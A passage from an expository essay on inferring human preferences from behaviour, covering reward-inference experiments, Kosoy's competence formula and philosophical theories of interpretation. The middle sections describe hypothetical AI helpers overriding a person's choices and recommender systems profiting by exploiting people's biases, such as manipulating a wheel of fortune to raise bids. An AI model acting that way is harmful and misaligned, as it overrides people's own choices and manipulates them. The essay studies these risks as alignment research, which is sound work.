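Rational behaviour can hide an agent's preferences. Chan and colleagues describe a maze with a distant reward of 4 and a nearer one that is worth either 0 or 1. A rational agent goes to the distant reward in both cases, so an observer can't tell from its route what the nearer one is worth. A short-sighted agent that can't see as far as the distant reward goes to the nearer one if it is worth 1. An observer who knows how short-sighted this agent is can therefore learn more from it than from the rational agent.

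They found the same effect with simulated drivers merging into traffic, using four reward functions that weighted speed and other goals differently. They scored the observer by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the observer gives the true reward function. An observer who has seen nothing and gives each of the four a probability of 25 per cent has a log loss of 1.39.

| Steps the driver looks ahead | Log loss after watching | Similarity of inferred to true rewards (1 is perfect) |
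|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.940 |
| 7 | 1.38 | 0.350 |

Drivers who looked seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever they wanted, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about their preferences. More short-sighted drivers went off the road to overtake if they valued speed enough. (The figures in the last column come from a different method, which returns a single best estimate.) Chan and colleagues tested biases in 20 randomly generated decision problems. All but one kind, modelled on people's uneven reactions to gains and losses, improved inference at some level of severity, but many other levels made it worse.

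These gains require an accurate model of the agent. When the observer treated a systematic bias as Boltzmann noise, the results were often worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept the prior, because a wrong model can make an observer confident of something false. If the four reward functions start at 25 per cent each and the observer ends up giving the true one 1 per cent, the log loss rises from 1.39 to 4.6.

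An approximate model was often good enough to avoid this. Observers who knew what kind of bias the agent had, but were wrong about how strong it was, usually did better than those who assumed Boltzmann noise. So did observers who confused two kinds of short-sightedness, one that ignores everything beyond a fixed number of steps and one that discounts the future steeply. This fits Hong and colleagues' finding that the error in the inferred reward stays in proportion to the error in the model of the agent. It has the same limitation, since the true reward function was always on a short list of candidates.

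### Mistakes about the available options

An observer who correctly models how the agent chooses can also be wrong about which options it was choosing between. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because she doesn't notice a cheaper, larger packet nearby. A robot that thinks she compared the two will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

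If the shopper picks something the robot thought was unavailable, the robot can tell that its list of options is wrong. Freedman and colleagues examine cases where it can't tell. They simulated a person demonstrating a route across a grid with patches of lava, and a robot that inferred how the person felt about lava and journey length. Regret is how much worse the robot did than one that knew the person's real options, so a negative figure means the mistake helped.

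| Options the robot assumes | Did the person have the best option? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Only some of the real ones | Yes | 0.04 |
| All the real ones and others | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some of the real ones and others | Yes | −0.001 |
| All the real ones and others | No | 0.23 |
| Some of the real ones and others | No | 2.06 |

The figures in the top two rows are opposite because swapping the robot's list with the person's turns a case from one row into a case from the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that if each mistake is as likely as its reverse, and the person would choose the same thing from either list, the gains and losses cancel, so the expected regret is zero. A wrong list can help because it may make the robot more confident of the truth than the evidence warrants.

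The last row is much worse because the robot can infer the opposite of the truth. Suppose a woman reaches the canteen late, when only burnt pasta and a burnt, salty soup are left, and takes the pasta. A robot using the lunchtime menu assumes she turned down salad and curry, and its list of options omits the soup. The burnt pasta is the worst option on that list, so the robot infers that she likes burnt food. If the list had also included the soup, the robot would at least have had some evidence that she dislikes salt. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that robots assume a long list of options rather than a short one.

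The average regret of 2.06 comes from 24 cases, a few of them extreme. The worst had a regret of 24.7, while the median was zero in every row. The lists were also random, which Freedman and colleagues concede is unrealistic. In a fifth grid they used a plausible human bias instead. The person took "goal" to mean the end of the journey and never considered routes that stopped elsewhere, including one that avoided the lava. The robot assumed that the person had rejected that route, and its regret was 0.67.

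### Overriding the person

A wrong reward function does damage only when somebody acts on it. In an appendix to their Occam's razor paper, Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a helper that maximises an inferred reward function gains by overriding a person who pursues it imperfectly. The gain equals the person's regret under that function, so it grows with how irrational the helper takes the person to be.

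Suppose a woman eats at the café nine days out of ten and has doughnuts on the tenth, and a helper infers that the café is worth 10 to her and doughnuts 4. It calculates that she gets 9.4 a day on average, and would get 10 if it ordered from the café for her every day. If the inference is right, she gains 0.6 a day. But if she has doughnuts on the tenth day because she enjoys the change, and they are worth 12 to her that day, she loses 0.2 a day on average. The helper would let her choose if its reward function included the value she places on choosing for herself, but it can't infer that value from her lunches, because nobody has ever offered to choose for her.

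The degenerate pairs show that what a helper does depends heavily on the planner it assumes. A helper that accepts $R_\pi$ has no reason to override any of her choices, because they are all right under that reward, while a helper that accepts $-R_\pi$ has a reason to override every lunch she chooses, because they are all wrong. Treating people as rational is therefore safer in that the helper doesn't override their choices, but it also means supplying cigarettes to the smoker who wants to quit.

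A system can also do harm by understanding someone's mistakes correctly. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) model a recommendation system and vary what it knows about people's biases, behaviour and values. They conclude that knowledge of irrationalities is more dangerous than knowledge of values, however powerful the system is. A system can profit from knowing people's values by giving them what they want, but it can profit from their biases without giving them anything.

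Suppose a man bids £2 for chocolate when a wheel of fortune stops at 10, and £3 when it stops at 80. A seller who knows that he likes better chocolate can earn an extra £1 by offering a better bar, but a seller who knows only how the wheel affects his bids can earn the same £1 on the ordinary bar by making the wheel stop at 80.

Gorman and Armstrong recommend that systems learn values directly instead of learning biases first and deducing values from behaviour. Chan and colleagues' experiments instead support modelling biases as well as possible. Each recommendation makes sense for a different kind of system. A good model of people's biases helps a system designed to help them avoid errors about what they value, but it also helps a system designed to get their money exploit those biases. A planner learned by a neural network can be moved from the first system to the second unchanged.

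## Where the missing assumptions could come from

People constantly infer each other's goals and mistakes, and they often reach the same conclusions. If a man keeps pulling at a door marked "push", everyone watching thinks that he wants to get through and has misread the sign, not that he enjoys pulling at doors. His behaviour fits both explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that if neither explanation is simpler, the observers must share further assumptions that they did not learn from observation.

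People with similar brains could share a false assumption, but a machine that made the same assumptions would at least interpret people as they interpret one another. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking for the smallest set of assumptions that would be enough to infer preferences from behaviour.

### Presumed competence

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, thinks behaviour can reveal more than they allow. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) she accepts that every policy is optimal for a reward function that rewards following exactly that policy. She argues that an observer can still ascribe a utility function on the basis of behaviour, by presuming that agents want fairly simple things and are fairly good at getting them. *PreDCA*, another writer's account of a talk she gave, has the formula:

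$$P(U) \;\propto\; \frac{2^{-K(U)}}{P_{\pi' \sim \xi}\left[\,U(\pi') \geq U(\pi)\,\right]}.$$

Here $U$ is a candidate utility function, $K(U)$ is its Kolmogorov complexity, $\pi$ is the agent's policy, and $\pi'$ is a policy drawn at random from a distribution $\xi$. The denominator is the probability that $\pi'$ serves $U$ at least as well as $\pi$ does. If only one random policy in 1,024 would, $U$ becomes 1,024 times as likely, a gain of 10 bits. We call this gain the agent's competence at $U$. The score of $U$ is the agent's competence at $U$ minus $K(U)$. Without the complexity term, a table would count as an agent, because it is perfectly competent at being exactly the table it is. The term rules this out because that goal takes an enormously long description.

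Suppose a woman's policy covers 20 situations. She goes to the café in 18 of them and has doughnuts in the other two, when she can smell frying. Suppose also that the draw is equally likely to produce any of the $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, possible policies. If she wants the café every time, 211 policies do at least as well as hers. One never misses the café, 20 miss it once and 190 miss it twice. The lengths in the table are invented but plausible.

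| What she wants | Policies at least as good as hers | Competence (bits) | Length (bits) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (zero reward) | 1,048,576 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| The café every time | 211 | 12.3 | 5 | 7.3 |
| Doughnuts every time | 1,048,555 | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| The café, except when she smells frying ($R_\pi$) | 1 | 20 | 9 | 11 |
| The reverse of that ($-R_\pi$) | 1,048,576 | 0 | 10 | −10 |

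The formula handles the indifferent and anti-greedy pairs well. All policies score equally under the zero reward, so no behaviour counts as competent at it. The woman would be about as incompetent as possible if her reward were $-R_\pi$, or if she wanted doughnuts every time. Competence therefore separates a reward function from its negative, which simplicity could not do reliably. In the earlier example, a perverse programming language favoured the reversed account by 10 bits. A competence of 12.3 bits outweighs that, and the margin would grow if the policy covered more situations.

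The greedy pair's reward, $R_\pi$, is harder to exclude. In the table it beats a plain preference for the café by 3.7 bits, or about 13 to 1, because the woman's temptation follows a simple rule. Adding "except when she smells frying" to her reward function takes 4 bits of length but gains 7.7 bits of competence. If she had slipped in two arbitrary situations instead, listing them would have taken about 7.6 bits, and the two accounts would be roughly level. So the formula favours neither account much when slips are random, but favours reading them as preferences when they are systematic. This gets worse when the policy covers more situations. With 200 situations and the smell of frying in 20 of them, the account on which she wants those doughnuts leads by about 87 bits.

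Three researchers who adapted Kosoy's proposal expected the opposite, that lower competence would usually explain an irrational act better than an odd exception in the utility function. They also expected simplicity and competence to need different weights, and suggested finding those weights by testing the method on simpler agents. Doubling the weight on length is just enough to restore the café preference when the policy covers 20 situations. With 200 situations, length would need more than 22 times the weight of competence, so weights that work for one agent may fail for another.

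They also suggested letting the probability of a utility function rise with competence up to a point and then fall, since people are intelligent but imperfect. That would make $R_\pi$ less probable, because everyone is perfectly competent at it by construction. But someone has to decide how imperfect people are, and Kim and colleagues' method needs the same kind of judgement to limit how far each demonstrator falls short.

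The result also depends on how the random policies are drawn. Kosoy's earlier definition of goal-directed intelligence compares the complexity of a goal with the complexity of the policies that achieve it. We can get a similar effect here by halving a policy's chance of being drawn for each extra bit in its description. $R_\pi$ is about as complex as the policy itself, so the penalty for its complexity cancels its gain in competence, and it scores no better than the zero reward. Kosoy gave much the same answer to a reader who asked about such contrived rewards.

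The café preference also loses its advantage, because "always go to the café" is a short policy. Competence now counts as evidence for a goal only if the goal is much easier to state than to achieve. In chess, for example, the rule for winning is short, but playing well takes a great deal of calculation. Even there, "play the best move" is a short description, so Kosoy also counted the time and memory a program uses. (She later found a version that doesn't need this, for an agent facing a very wide range of possible environments, where no program can compute the best policy.) Most observers can already tell that a chess player wants to win, however. Choosing a lunch takes so little skill that it provides almost no evidence of this kind.

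False beliefs also cause difficulty. The formula measures competence in the actual world, so a woman who never visits the café because she wrongly thinks it is shut appears highly skilled at getting doughnuts. Kosoy's earlier definition let an agent have its own beliefs but penalised those far from a standard prior. An ordinary mistake about opening hours might then add a penalty of only a few bits, but the observer would have to choose the prior.

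Kosoy suspects that the utility function of an imperfect agent is somewhat ambiguous, and suggests resolving the ambiguity arbitrarily or by acting cautiously. When a reader objected that different utility functions can have the same optimal policy, Kosoy replied that the aim is to produce behaviour that serves the agent's utility function, which may not require identifying it. This answer works well for reward shaping, where a helper can often use any of the equivalent functions, but not for temptation, where the helper has to choose between bringing the café lunch and the doughnuts.

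*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) takes a related approach, adapting the maximum causal entropy model to measure how strongly an agent's behaviour is directed at a given utility function, or at any function in a set. One of the measure's designers has said, from memory, that the score also rises as a policy falls further below a random one. If so, an observer could infer from a high score that the café matters to the woman's choices, but would still have to assume she is competent to infer whether she seeks it or avoids it.

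Kosoy's proposal uses the utility function that the user had before the machine started running, so the machine can't improve its score by changing her preferences, for example by showing her advertisements. But the proposal also ignores any later change of mind she has for good reasons.

### Looking inside the agent

The theorem about planners and rewards treats both as functions, regardless of how an agent computes them. Agents with the same policy can compute it in different ways, so *Future directions for ambitious value learning* suggests using the planner's internal structure to choose between planner-reward pairs that behaviour cannot distinguish. For people, this means looking inside their brains.

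Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the idea with a game of poker between Alice and Bob. Alice holds two kings, and the shared cards are a king, a queen, two tens and a seven, giving her a full house. Bob can beat it only with the other two tens, one of the 990 pairs he might hold, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice must either call, which ends the hand and pays the winner, or fold. She calls. She may want to win the money, or she may be attracted to Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win a large pot. On this hand, the two reward functions are negatives of each other.

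| | Program for money | Program for love |
|---|---|---|
| What Alice uses to estimate her chance of winning | The cards | Bob's behaviour |
| Her estimate on this hand | Over 99% | Say 30% |
| When she calls | If the estimate is above 50% | If the estimate is below 50% |
| What she does | Calls | Calls |

Anyone who could read the program would know which Alice it described. They could also rule out the degenerate pairs as descriptions of how she decides, because neither program looks up the policy and assigns reward for following it.

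Most people would settle the matter by watching Alice play a hand where she knew Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would work in practice, but point out that we make many normative assumptions whenever we interpret other people. For instance, if she called with a losing hand, we would have to assume that she had not misread the cards.

Reading the program works only if its variables mean what their names suggest. In the program for love, suppose the variable labelled as Alice's chance of winning actually holds Bob's chance. She then calls when Bob is likely to lose, so although the instructions are the same, she wants the money and uses his behaviour only to judge his cards. This is the symbol grounding problem: what connects an internal symbol to the thing it stands for? The problem is worse for brains because nobody has labelled their variables.

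A researcher could record when the variable rises. If it rises when Alice has good cards, it probably concerns her own chances, and if it rises when Bob bets boldly, it probably concerns his. This would be evidence that a record of behaviour doesn't contain. But suppose Bob bluffs, and the variable rises although his cards are poor. It may be a mistaken estimate of his cards or an accurate measure of his confidence. To call it a mistake, the researcher must already have decided what the variable is for.

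The brain may also contain more than one candidate for the reward. A smoker's brain might have one signal that tracks the relief a cigarette would bring and another that tracks progress towards quitting, and both might influence what the smoker does. A complete map of the brain would show how the two interact, but the researcher would still need to assume which one represents what the smoker values.

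### Asking people

Alice could also say whether she wants Bob or his money. Her answer would be more behaviour to interpret, but interpreting it requires only the modest assumption that people's sincere statements about what they want are usually true. That assumption rules out all three degenerate pairs as accounts of what people value, because hardly anyone claims to want nothing, to want only to follow their own policy, or to hate everything they choose.

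Armstrong built a research agenda on such judgements in 2019. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* describes the agenda as starting from partial preferences, which are simple judgements that one thing is better than another, each tied to how the person pictured the situation. These judgements can be about ordinary outcomes or about the person's own preferences. The procedure sorts them into levels and combines them from the top down, updating itself after each level, to produce a utility function over whole histories of the world.

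Suppose the smoker prefers a cigarette to no cigarette with a strength of 3, and good health to smoking with a strength of 2. The smoker also holds the higher-level view that cravings should count for half. The procedure applies this view first, which reduces the cigarette preference to 1.5, so the health preference is stronger. But if the same person says on another evening that worries about health should count for half, the cigarette preference is stronger, by 3 to 1.

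Such changes are a real danger, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence of them at several levels. Joan Miller attributed the differences between American and Indian explanations of the same behaviour to contrasting ideas of what a person is, rather than to differences in information or reasoning ability. Giving both groups more facts would therefore not necessarily make their explanations agree.

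People within one culture disagree too. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied judgements about the Allais paradox, which involves two choices. In the usual version, the first is between \$1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of \$1 million, a 10 per cent chance of \$5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The second is between an 11 per cent chance of \$1 million and a 10 per cent chance of \$5 million. Many people take the certain million in the first and the chance of \$5 million in the second.

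Savage's axioms forbid that combination. Both options in the first choice include an 89 per cent chance of \$1 million, and removing it from both produces the second choice, so anyone who takes the certain \$1 million should also take the 11 per cent chance of it. Slovic and Tversky's participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. A helper might record these people's caution as a preference or as a mistake, depending on whether it asked them before or after the argument.

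Armstrong and Mindermann cite research by Howard Schuman and Jacob Ludwig (1983), which found that the order of questions can change what people say about their own values. They add that people are partly unaware of their own biases. A planner built from people's accounts of themselves would probably be too rational, and the mistakes that people overlook would end up in the reward function as things they want.

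People may still agree about the man pulling at the door. Judgements seem to vary mostly in hard cases, but those are the cases where a helper needs guidance. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that any division of a policy into planner and reward contains information about whoever made the division, including their culture, their personality and how they were asked the question.

An observer could compare several sources of evidence about the same person, as later discussion has suggested. For example, someone may treat applicants of different races differently and also disapprove of doing so. The observer can infer from this conflict that at least one of these responses doesn't express the person's values, but not which one. If most sources agree, the observer may need fewer assumptions.

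*New year, new research agenda post* proposes modelling people as they would prefer to be modelled. For example, a man might object to a model that treats his religious fasting as a failure to eat, and the observer would then look for one that treats it as a commitment. Some of the normative assumptions would then come from the person being modelled instead of the observer. But the observer also has to learn these preferences, which requires an initial model of the man. Two observers who start with different models might each find that he seems to endorse theirs.

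### Radical interpretation and the intentional stance

A similar problem arises in the philosophy of language. In the 1970s Donald Davidson considered an interpreter who meets a speaker of a completely unknown language. Suppose the speaker utters a certain sentence whenever it rains. She may mean "it is raining" and be right, or she may mean "it is dry" and be wrong every time. The interpreter has to work out her meanings and her beliefs together, just as an observer of behaviour has to work out the reward and the planner together. The speaker who is always wrong corresponds to the anti-greedy pair.

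Davidson's answer was the principle of charity, by which an interpreter reads a speaker as mostly right and mostly consistent by the interpreter's own standards. He did not think this assumption could turn out to be false, because we would have no reason to attribute any beliefs to a creature whose beliefs we could not find mostly true and consistent. On this view, the anti-greedy pair would not describe a mind, so we would not need evidence to reject it.

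Charity of this kind is good at ruling out the possibility that someone is wrong about almost everything, but it gives little help with particular mistakes. Suppose a woman walks past an open café. She may be wrong about its opening hours, or she may know it is open and prefer doughnuts. Either way, she can be right about nearly everything else and mostly rational, so charity doesn't tell the interpreter which explanation is correct.

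David Lewis set out a fuller list of constraints in "Radical Interpretation" (1974). He imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including those about his brain, and asked how these facts determine what Karl believes, wants and means. One constraint is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Another, Lewis's version of charity, is roughly that Karl should believe and want what we would in his place, given his history.

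Lewis's principle of charity takes the person's history into account, which makes it more useful than Davidson's for explaining error. If the woman found the café shut on the last three days, anyone in her position might expect it to be shut today, so charity supports the explanation that she is mistaken. If she has just walked past its lit windows and full tables, charity supports the explanation that she prefers doughnuts.

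Lewis saw that the demand for good reasons was not enough on its own. In 1983 he noted that we can distort a person's beliefs and desires together so that the distortions cancel out and behaviour stays the same. The umbrella example did this by rescaling probabilities and utilities, and the usual remedy, that an outcome is worth the same in every state, is an assumption of the kind Lewis had in mind. (A participant in the discussion of Kosoy's work remarked that the impossibility of deducing preferences from behaviour was already a basic result in philosophy and economics.)

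Charity works less well when the interpreter and the person are very different. An interpreter who could not imagine choosing to go hungry might decide that a hermit is confused about food. Lewis's constraint allows for a different upbringing, but someone still has to judge what the interpreter would want after living the hermit's life. In cases of temptation, the interpreter may have no settled view to attribute to the person, since most of us, with the woman's history, would want the doughnuts, eat them and regret it.

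*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) assumes that a person's values are consistent with one another. It argues that human values have a rational structure in which some give rise to others, so an observer who models a person's mind can infer values from other values as well as from behaviour. Suppose a woman keeps promises and avoids lying because she wants people to be able to trust her. An observer could infer that she would object to a misleading half-truth, even if she has never had occasion to tell one. A list of separate utilities would not support this inference. Relying on this structure also makes an early mistake more serious, because an observer who thinks she keeps promises only to avoid punishment will expect her to welcome any half-truth that nobody can detect.

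Daniel Dennett described a more practical method, which he called the intentional stance. The observer works out what a system ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its nature, then predicts that it will act rationally on both. If these predictions are reliable, Dennett counts the system as having beliefs and desires. If they fail, the observer can examine how the system is built.

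*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) expresses the idea mathematically. It treats a system as if it were trying to maximise the probability of some goal event, which is simpler than a full utility function. It starts from a definition of an as-if agent relative to a theory of rationality and a set of cognitive parameters, so whether something counts as an agent depends partly on the theory the observer brings. Kosoy also connects her work with Dennett's, saying that the intentional stance is an efficient description when a policy is much more complex than the goal and beliefs behind it.

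Dennett's method gives an observer a practical reason to reject the indifferent and greedy pairs. The observer needs the whole policy to build either pair, so neither can predict anything the observer doesn't already know. But a sensible pair and its negation give the same predictions from the same information. To exclude the negation, the observer has to follow Dennett's instruction to ascribe the desires that the system ought to have, and a judgement about what a person ought to want is a normative assumption.

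### Is there a fact to find?

If two interpretations predict a person's behaviour equally well, Dennett thinks there may be no further fact about which is correct. Armstrong takes a similar view of dividing a person into a planner and a reward. He told Kokotajlo that the division is a stance, which Dennett adopts to predict people and Armstrong adopts to find and satisfy their preferences. On this view, the division is not a natural fact about the world, so a programmer who chooses normative assumptions would be partly deciding what counts as a person's preferences, and no discovery about the brain could show that the decision was false.

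Shah's doubts start from psychology. He would be astonished if people had a reward in their heads that they were trying to maximise and that drove their actions. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* likewise holds that many people are goal-directed even though they don't choose actions using a goal built into their brains. Kokotajlo, who expects a mature theory of the mind to have many components, is less sure than Armstrong that the division is not a natural fact.

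A mind with many components might resemble a firm. Suppose the sales department wants to sell as much as possible, the finance department wants a high profit on each sale, and the price is a compromise between them. Even if an observer knew everything about both departments and how they bargain, the answer to what the firm itself wants would still depend on whose goals counted as the firm's and whose influence counted as interference.

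Realists can reply that an agent can have a reward that isn't stored in any one place, just as a gas has a temperature although no single molecule does. Kosoy, in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, finds the objection that humans have no utility function deeply unconvincing. She regards expected utility as a useful model justified by the theories built on it, including control theory and game theory, so she doesn't think it needs a conclusive proof. Lewis was even more confident. If someone showed him that all the known constraints allowed two perfect but different interpretations of Karl, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the constraints.

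Lewis's reply is hard to refute because it implies that every remaining ambiguity is a sign that something is missing. The comparison with temperature is easier to test. Physicists accept temperature because it predicts what happens when they put two bodies in contact, and a realist about rewards should be able to offer a similar prediction. Shah thinks the laws of physics are real partly because they stay the same when the initial conditions change, which suggests an analogous test for rewards. If scientists could alter one component of a mind, and the rest then pursued a new target with the same skills and the same characteristic mistakes, there would be good reason to call that component the reward.

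Thirst comes fairly close to being separate from beliefs. A thirsty visitor uses what he knows about a building to look for a tap, and if he gets hungry he uses the same knowledge to look for the kitchen. If he is wrong about where the stairs are, he will take the same wrong turn in both cases. A wish to be a good parent is harder to separate, because it consists partly of beliefs about what good parents do, and changing those beliefs would change the wish. Realism therefore seems more plausible for some wants than for others, and the wants that matter most to people may be the hardest cases.

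*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) questions whether preferences should be the target at all, and criticises defining human values as preferences. It proposes that an AI system should meet standards suited to its social role, such as assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those standards. The normative assumptions would then be public rules that people could debate, instead of settings inside an inference method.

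This would remove the need for a complete reward function in many ordinary cases. Suppose people agree that a lunch assistant should mention relevant facts, ask before ordering and not exploit people's weaknesses. The assistant should tell the woman that the café is open, whether she is mistaken, tempted or fond of doughnuts. But if she asks it to choose a route for her walk, it may still have to decide whether the smell of frying is a temptation to protect her from or one of the things she enjoys about going out.
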